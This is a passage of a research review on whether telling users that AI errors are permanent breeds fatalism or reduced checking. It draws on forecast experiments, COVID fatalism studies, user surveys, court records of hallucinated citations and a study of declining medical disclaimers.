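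However, the odds did not clearly protect that trust from error. Trust fell in all the groups when the forecasts became worse, and the size of the fall didn't differ significantly between groups. LeClerc describes the odds as a kind of insulation against distrust, which is more than this test supports.

When the worse forecasts came first, the odds made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Students who had already seen the worse forecasts also trusted the better ones less (2.36 on average) than students who saw the better ones first (2.86). If AI users react in the same way, a notice that errors are unavoidable will do little to improve the decisions or trust of someone whose first week with an assistant goes badly.

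A chance of frost is more like a confidence level on each AI answer than a notice that errors are permanent. When salt wasn't worth buying, students who saw the chance of frost bought it 16% of the time, compared with 26% for students who didn't see it. When salt was worth buying, they bought it 77% of the time, compared with 70%. The chance of frost helped students be more selective because it changed from night to night, so a notice that never changes can't help people in the same way.

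The odds did mislead students in one situation, when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%. Salt was then worth its price, but students who saw the odds bought it less often than those who did not. A 20% chance may have sounded low. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake with a stated error rate of 5%, which sounds small but is twice her break-even rate of 2.5%.

### Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary

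The decision aid's advice was sound, but students mostly ignored it. It recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights with better forecasts, and 25 of those nights had no frost. On average, students followed the advice for only three nights before abandoning it. LeClerc then explained the advice to new groups, either by showing the arithmetic or by comparing it to a long series of coin tosses, where the benefit appears only over time. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust.

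The bookkeeper would find her checks just as discouraging. If 5% of answers are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she will find nothing in 96 of every 100 checks, even though each check saves her an average of $10 after the cost of checking. A notice that errors are permanent gives her a general reason to keep checking, like the explanations that failed in LeClerc's experiment.

Adding the chance of frost to correct advice made students follow it more in a further experiment by LeClerc, which tested the same question as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). LeClerc analysed data from 354 students and set the penalty at $5,000, so that salt was worth buying when the chance of frost was at least 20%. Including the chance of frost also cut the average cost of the students' decisions from $1,050 a night to $991. The best possible figure was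 $920.

LeClerc also tried to reduce false alarms by having the aid recommend salt only when the chance of frost reached 30%. This made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. With a threshold of 40%, students reported more trust than with the most cautious aid, which recommended salt at 10%, but they agreed with the advice no more often than students who had never seen it.

This game is more like daily use of an AI assistant than a survey about sea levels is, because the students used the forecasts repeatedly and faced consequences for their mistakes. But they learned the true temperature after every decision, and the bookkeeper gets no such feedback.

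Some health research suggests that being candid about uncertainty helps in the long run. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes an online trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. It concludes that speaking with certainty can have benefits at first but do damage later if the certainty isn't warranted. The more candid announcement gave a range for the vaccine's effectiveness and also explained the uncertainty, so the trial can't show which of the two mattered.

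Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, also advise health officials to consider long-term effects. They suggest presenting uncertainty positively where possible, for example as a sign that the evidence is still growing. That is difficult when the uncertainty is permanent, so an AI provider would need another positive message, such as a falling error rate or a check that catches errors.

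### Threats that seem unstoppable

Research on health warnings suggests that the second kind of encouragement matters a great deal. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, in which people respond to a warning in two steps:

1. They judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the warning.
2. If the threat worries them, they judge whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to carry it out. If they think so, they act to reduce the danger. If not, they try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

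"Some errors will always remain" warns people of a threat without telling them what they can do about it. Under Witte's model, a bookkeeper who is worried about errors but sees no way to catch them might stop thinking about them and keep relying on the system, which would be fatalistic overtrust. A less worried bookkeeper would ignore the notice. A misread payment term may not frighten anyone enough to make them consider whether they can prevent it, so the model probably applies better when people ask an AI system about symptoms or medicines.

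*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) tested two messages that differed in roughly this way. On 27 March 2020, 851 people in the United States read one of two opinion pieces or nothing. Both began with the same paragraph about a deadly, invisible virus. One then argued that the virus was unstoppable and it would be better to let it run its course. The other said that social distancing would not eradicate the virus but was working in China and South Korea, and would buy time for a vaccine.

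| Compared with no message | "Unstoppable" | "Won't eradicate it, but works" |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Rose by 0.17 standard deviations | Fell by 0.22 |
| Intention to support distancing and similar measures | No change (0.00) | Rose by 0.21 |

The first message made people slightly more fatalistic but did not change what they intended to do. The second made people more willing to act, even though it said the problem would remain. These results are reassuring about fatalism, but intentions are easier to maintain than two years of social distancing.

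Hayes and Clerk argue that fatalism links the messages to people's intentions, and fatalism was strongly correlated with intentions (−0.78). But some of that correlation comes from overlap between the questionnaires. The fatalism scale included the statement that social distancing is not a good way to fight the virus, and the intentions scale measured whether people planned to keep their distance. The messages also differed in more than whether they recommended an effective action. The hopeful one included an appeal to togetherness, and the gloomy one included the claim that distancing wasn't worth it. No group was given only the information that the virus would remain.

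On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 4.06 to the statement that forces beyond their influence controlled the spread of the virus, but only 2.42 to the statement that it didn't matter what they did to try to stop it. Many evidently believed that they couldn't control the pandemic but could still do something useful. The bookkeeper similarly needs to believe both that she can't make the assistant perfect and that her checks still catch most of its mistakes.

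Fatalism may also persist because it is comforting. In Hayes and Clerk's study, more fatalistic people reported less fear and insecurity, but also more depression. Hayes and Clerk suggest that people feel less strain when they stop trying to control an outcome. If so, users who have stopped checking an AI system's output for errors may feel better about the system, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

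### When more danger leads to less effort

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) found that people greatly overestimated how infectious and dangerous the virus was, compared with expert opinion. The more infectious they thought it was, the less willing they were to protect themselves, which the researchers call the "fatalism effect". Giving people the experts' figures partly corrected the overestimate.

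A simple calculation (not the researchers' model) shows why this can be reasonable for someone with such beliefs. Suppose a person has 20 risky contacts a month and could cut them to 10.

| Believed chance of infection per contact | Infected after 20 contacts | Infected after 10 contacts | Benefit of cutting contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 9 points |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
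| 30% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

As the risk of infection rises, caution at first becomes more worthwhile. But someone who thinks they are almost certain to be infected even if they are careful has little reason to be careful.

AI errors usually work differently, because each one causes its own loss. Suppose the bookkeeper has 40 contracts, the AI's error rate is 5%, and she has time to check only 20. She can expect errors to cost $1,000 if she checks none and $600 if she checks 20, so spending $200 on checks saves her $400 in losses. Each check is worth more when the error rate is higher.

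Someone who wants a perfect set of contracts may find checking them almost pointless, because the chance of at least one remaining error is 87% with no checks and still 71% after 20. People who prefer whatever offers the best chance of perfection, as many did in Dietvorst's experiments, may therefore be the most likely to become fatalistic about errors that cannot be eliminated. A provider could help by describing what a check saves rather than whether any errors will remain.

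Cancer researchers have studied fatalism too. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* defines it as the belief that catching a disease and dying are difficult to avoid, and links such beliefs to hopelessness and less motivation to change unhealthy behaviour, including behaviour related to cancer. These associations don't show that fatalism causes inaction. People with little access to treatment may have good reasons to expect the worst and to avoid screening.

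### Naming a check

Witte's model implies that telling users errors will remain should have a different effect from also telling them that a particular check catches most of those errors. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI. An experiment could give everyone the same assistant, contracts and error rate, and vary only two sentences, one about the remaining errors and one about the check.

| | No check named | Check named |
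|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the future | "About 5 answers in 100 are wrong." | "About 5 answers in 100 are wrong. Comparing an answer with the original clause catches 4 errors in 5." |
| Errors described as permanent | "About 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and we don't expect this to reach zero." | "About 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and we don't expect this to reach zero. Comparing an answer with the original clause catches 4 errors in 5." |

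If Witte's model applies, describing the errors as permanent should reduce checking only when the notice doesn't name a way to check for them. Hayes and Clerk's results suggest instead that naming a check might increase checking by about the same amount whether or not the notice calls the errors permanent, and that calling them permanent might make little difference. Fatalism would then be a minor concern, and the provider's main task would be to explain how to catch errors.

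If, after reading the sentence saying that errors are permanent, people expected a check to catch fewer of them, that would be direct evidence of fatalism. The experiment should also include some contracts where a mistake would be expensive and some where it would hardly matter, because LeClerc's students show that people can take precautions more often and still not often enough when a risk is small but worth guarding against.

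A notice that recommends checking an AI system's answer should suggest a check that users can make. Someone who asks about chest pain at night may have nothing to compare the answer with. Advice to check it gives that person false comfort, and a notice identifying which questions need a doctor would be more useful.

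## Surveys, interviews and records of real use

Surveys and records can show how people respond to AI errors in ordinary life, but they are weak evidence of why. For example, if people who know about errors check more, the knowledge may have led them to check, or checking may have shown them the errors. No survey or record covered here looks separately at people who had been told that errors cannot be eliminated. Surveys and records are still useful because they cover what people do with their own questions and their own time, whereas most of the experiments lasted less than an hour and gave people nothing to check the advice against.

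### Trust and stakes

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a winter 2024–25 survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used such a system, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had noticed one. About half (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Only two people said they now used ChatGPT less as a supporting tool, although others described going back to Google for facts or avoiding ChatGPT for important work.

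In written responses, 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but gave a figure of 70–80% for information that had to be correct. An answer from ChatGPT is no more likely to be true when little depends on it, so Ryser and colleagues aren't quite right to interpret such responses as calibrated trust. Higher stakes raise *L*, the loss from an error, and so make checking more valuable. These participants seem to have described a sensible policy for checking as a level of trust. The survey couldn't show whether their trust matched ChatGPT's reliability, because nobody measured how often its answers to them were right.

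Of the participants, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. About a quarter decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error, which is close to selective vigilance. One participant had independently worked out most of the rule in the first section, and checked more when an error would matter more, when the answer seemed less logical, and when they knew too little to judge it.

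Others checked only when an answer seemed strange. This catches errors that look wrong, but a hallucination is by definition plausible. Suppose 5 of the bookkeeper's 100 answers are wrong and only 2 of those 5 look odd. If she checks only the odd-looking answers, she will miss 3 errors however careful her checks are.

The survey relies on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. Some participants said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted that they accepted its summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may know more about AI than most users do. The questionnaire may also have changed some of the attitudes it was measuring, because it included an example of a hallucination and at least two people seem to have lost trust after reading it. One of them wondered about giving up ChatGPT altogether, but the survey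 didn't follow participants to see whether such reactions lasted.

### Knowing about errors and checking for them

Larger surveys suggest that people check less than this. Ryser and colleagues cite two of them. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI content (27% in Germany).

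Some of the disagreement may come from how the survey questions were worded. A person who checks contracts but not dinner recipes "verifies selectively", and could also truthfully say they have relied on unverified output. In the smaller survey, 62% of users (the 51% who checked selectively and the 11% who never did) left at least some output unchecked, which is close to KPMG's 66%. Researchers can't distinguish selective vigilance from carelessness unless they ask which answers people leave unchecked.

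To find fatalism, a survey has to identify people who know that AI makes errors and still don't check. Ryser and colleagues asked users about both, but didn't report how the answers overlap. About 18% of users hadn't heard of hallucinations and 11% never checked, so everyone who never checked may have been unaware of the problem. The researchers have published the anonymised responses, so the overlap could be counted.

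### Reactions to an invented reference

*Who's Sorry Now*, by Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), describes in more detail how people say they would react to a single hallucination. In the main analysis, 162 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, Alice asked for a reference on mindfulness, looked it up and found that it didn't exist. The chatbot apologised and gave her a real one. Participants rated how they would react to such a mistake and explained their ratings in their own words.

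Two researchers read the explanations independently and each drafted a set of categories, or codes. They refined the codes in two rounds of discussion and settled the remaining disagreements with the rest of the team. The table shows how often each code applied to the invented reference.

| Reaction | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Trust depends on how the AI performs in future | 20.1% |
| Accepts that AI can make mistakes | 20.1% |
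| Distrusts the AI | 17.5% |
| Plans to change how they use it | 15.5% |
| Believes AI can improve | 14.4% |
| Considers the error severe | 8.2% |
| Expects higher accuracy | 5.7% |
| Blames the user | 4.1% |

The shares add up to about 106%, so some answers must have received more than one code. The researchers recruited 195 people and excluded 33 from the main analysis, leaving 162. But the shares correspond to whole numbers of people out of 194, so the coders seem to have included nearly everyone recruited.

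These codes don't closely match the four responses in the first section. For example, someone who accepts that AI makes mistakes might check more carefully or stop checking, and someone who plans to change how they use it might check every reference or never ask for one again. The boundaries between the codes are also unclear. The paper's example of conditional trust is a person who wouldn't be angry but "likely wouldn't use the chatbot again", because they would expect another mistake. That sounds more like abandonment, and for the reason attribution theory gives, that the person expects the cause of the error to last.

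The apologies are more directly relevant to the message that errors cannot be eliminated. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that sympathised with Alice and one that explained the mistake. The explanation for the invented reference presented error as part of how the system works: the chatbot makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification". Participants had no clear preference for this apology over the bare one (*p* = 0.04, which missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set for multiple comparisons). In another conversation, where the chatbot got the time of a booking wrong and explained that it had overlooked a time zone, participants clearly preferred the explanation to both alternatives.

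People may welcome an explanation of a particular mistake more than a statement about the machine's nature. But the two mistakes also differed in seriousness and in how easily Alice could have spotted them. Participants chose the apology they liked, and nobody measured whether it affected their trust.

### How many errors people expect and accept

Einhorn proposed that people expect algorithms to err, while the research on the perfect automation schema suggests that many expect near-perfection. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany that supports Einhorn on this point. Interviewers asked about algorithms that assess whether people will repay debts, commit another crime, suit a job or live healthily. For example, respondents imagined 100 insolvent people and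 estimated how many of them the credit agency Schufa would mistakenly rate as solvent, then gave the highest number they would accept.

Respondents expected error rates of about 20% to 30% but would accept only 5% to 7%. Few thought the algorithms were perfect. Respondents didn't consistently expect or accept more errors from algorithms than from human experts, so their low tolerance for errors wasn't specific to machines.

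The paper's title is only partly right about credit scoring. Rebitschek and colleagues converted each person's answers into an accuracy score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 that Schufa reports. About 46% of respondents overestimated the algorithm's accuracy and 33% underestimated it. The title is better supported for COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict reoffending, where 61% overestimated the algorithm's accuracy.

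People who expected more errors also accepted more, but not in proportion. If individuals followed the same pattern when they changed their minds, a notice that raised the bookkeeper's estimate of the assistant's error rate would make her a little more tolerant, but would also widen the gap between the error rate she expects and the rate she considers acceptable. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it compared different people at one moment. Tolerant people may just be more willing to admit that errors are common.

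People may also use a system whose error rate is higher than the one they call acceptable. Respondents didn't have to choose between the algorithm and an alternative, and someone who wants at most 5 errors in 100 may still use a system that makes 20 if a human would make 25. It is also hard to name an acceptable rate without knowing what it implies. If 21 of 1,000 borrowers will default, an algorithm with the average error rates that respondents accepted would correctly flag 20 people and wrongly flag 58.

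### A week of uncertain forecasts

Respondents to that survey mostly judged algorithms they had never used. For *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave a scheduling tool to drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash, who had real earnings at stake. The tool estimated what they would earn in each hour of the week and recommended when to work. Fifty-one drivers started the study, and 33 completed seven days of use within two weeks.

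The researchers assigned each driver to one of four displays. The first showed average earnings for the week, the second showed them for each day, and the third showed a range for the week from a bad outcome to a good one. The fourth showed the same range but worded it more guardedly, describing what a driver following the schedule would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. All four also gave estimates for each hour.

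| Display | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with guarded wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are estimates from statistical models, for days when earnings seemed to fall short of the tool's forecast.

Before using the tool, drivers who saw a range trusted it more than drivers who saw only a weekly average. This agrees with van der Bles and colleagues' finding that a numerical range does little harm to trust. Adding guarded wording to the range removed this advantage. Drivers who saw the guarded range gave the tool the lowest daily trust ratings, yet they relied on it more than those who saw the weekly average.

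The results don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that the guarded wording accounts for some of this reliance. The guarded display also included ranges, so it should be compared with the other range display, and the difference in reliance between those two was small and not significant (*p* = 0.49). The study also defined reliance in an unusual way, counting drivers who failed to complete the next day's survey as not relying on the tool. The measure therefore combines loss of interest in the tool with loss of interest in the study.

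Drivers were more likely to keep relying on the tool when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had predicted. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two had shaped their willingness to follow it. Another lost trust partly because he found it hard to believe that any driver could earn as little as the low end of the forecast range. The range was meant to be candid about uncertainty, but it looked to him like a mistake.

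Drivers' earnings are uncertain because customers are unpredictable, so this study is about chance in the outcome more than faults in the system. The drivers could check a forecast only by going to work.

### Staying but using the system less well

Some people keep using an AI system but put less into it, a response not covered by the four in the first section. *The guarded engagement loop* (Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref, 2026) calls this guarded engagement. Users who feel at risk give the system less context, stop after one or two attempts instead of refining the answer, and avoid unfamiliar or ambitious tasks. The answers get worse as a result, which users take as proof that the system is unreliable, so they become more guarded.

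If this happens, a notice could change *p*, the chance that an answer is wrong, although the first section assumed it wouldn't. Suppose the bookkeeper reads that errors are permanent, decides the assistant isn't worth much effort, and pastes in single clauses instead of whole contracts. The assistant no longer sees the definitions on page 2, and its error rate on her questions rises from 5% to 15%. She would conclude that the notice was right, and a survey would record her as a continuing user.

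The paper offers a model and six propositions for others to test, but no data. Syharat and colleagues describe the loop as a proposed mechanism that probably varies between people and tasks. They focus mainly on privacy, security and ethical objections, which give people a reason to withhold information, whereas a warning about accuracy gives a careful user a reason to supply more. The computer science students who saw reminders to check their AI tutor wrote slightly longer messages than the others, the opposite of guarded engagement, but a four-word difference on one assignment is very weak evidence. Chat logs would be a better test, since they record how much context people give and how soon they stop.

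### Invented citations in court

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief without checking the cases it cited, which ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the wide publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but he calls that assumption naive.

According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he logged 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is very high, all things considered.

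Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It misses invented material that nobody noticed, and Robert notes that its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as more decisions from those quarters are found.

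The trend isn't the same everywhere. Lee's tracker of British cases had 76 entries in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) and reached 100 eight weeks later, on 28 October 2026, as Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so the rise could reflect more suspicion or a more thorough search as well as more fake citations.

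Above all, the trackers count failures but not attempts. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, or how many invented citations they catch before filing. Use is probably growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. If use is rising while the number of recorded failures falls, recorded failures per AI-assisted filing must be falling even faster. This could be because the models invent fewer cases, because lawyers check more, or because courts have stopped remarking on invented citations.

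These records are poor evidence of fatalism, because citations are easy to check. Looking up a case shows almost at once whether it exists, so *d*, the chance that a check catches the error, is close to 1. If a lookup costs a lawyer $5 of time and a fake citation costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 1 citation in 1,000 is fake. A lawyer who knows this is unlikely to believe that checking is pointless. Haste or misplaced trust seems a more likely explanation, even in extreme cases. Masnick reported one such case in *ai hallucinations* on the website Techdirt: in June 2026, lawyers who had been caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

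People representing themselves account for most of Charlotin's cases, according to Hicks, and for about 64 of Lee's 100 entries. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who says such people turn to free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford a lawyer. They may never have heard of the Manhattan case and may not know where to look up a citation or how to tell whether a real case supports their argument.

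### Fewer medical disclaimers

Chatbots now give users fewer cautions, which may also be changing how users behave. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They measured how often the answers said that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. The rate fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

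The starting point comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor. They used the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice shown beside the conversation on a chatbot's website. They finished testing in April 2025, several generations of models ago.

They also report that the share of medical image responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

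Even when disclaimers were more common, they were rare where they would have been most useful. Across all the years, models attached them to 12.6% of answers about mental health, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines and their interactions. A user who relied on disclaimers to decide what to check would have checked too few answers about medicines.

Sharma and colleagues fear that people will mistake fluent answers for a doctor's advice, but they studied only the models' output. The standard ChatGPT warning had little effect in trials, so losing these disclaimers may not have changed behaviour much. Their loss still complicates comparisons over time. If people check answers less in 2026 than in 2023, they may have seen fewer disclaimers, but they have also used more accurate models and had three years to form habits.

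### Reasons for not checking

A record of use looks the same whatever a person's reason for not checking an answer. To learn the reason, we need to know what the person believed about the answer and about checking it.

| Reason | Expects errors? | Thinks a check would work? | What should lead to more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No | May not have considered it | Learning that errors occur |
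| Haste | Yes | Yes | More time, or a quicker check |
| Cost | Yes | Yes, but can't afford it | A free source or free expert help |
| Low stakes | Yes | Yes, but it isn't worth the effort | Nothing, and nothing needs to |
| Fatalism | Yes | No, and is mistaken | Seeing checks catch errors |

The survey by Ryser and colleagues contains an example of nearly every reason for not checking. One person "thought ChatGPT was reputable", and another assumed that its information came from valid Google sources. Both are forms of ignorance. A third blamed laziness, which is closest to haste, and several didn't bother to check trivial facts. Pfefferkorn's account suggests that people without lawyers don't check because of the cost.

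The remark closest to fatalism was "Google is not always right either", from a participant who doubted the check as well as the answer. It is only a hint of fatalism, because it is also true, and someone who doubts Google might still consult a textbook. Only 3% of participants explained why they didn't verify, so the survey can't show how common any of these reasons is.

A better survey would ask people about the last AI answer they used without checking. It would ask how likely they thought the answer was to be wrong, what they could have checked it against, how long that would have taken, and whether the check would have revealed an error.

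Researchers could also change one obstacle at a time and see who starts checking. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compare AI's legal work with real court records. If people who have such a tool open still file invented cases, the price of checking can't be the reason.
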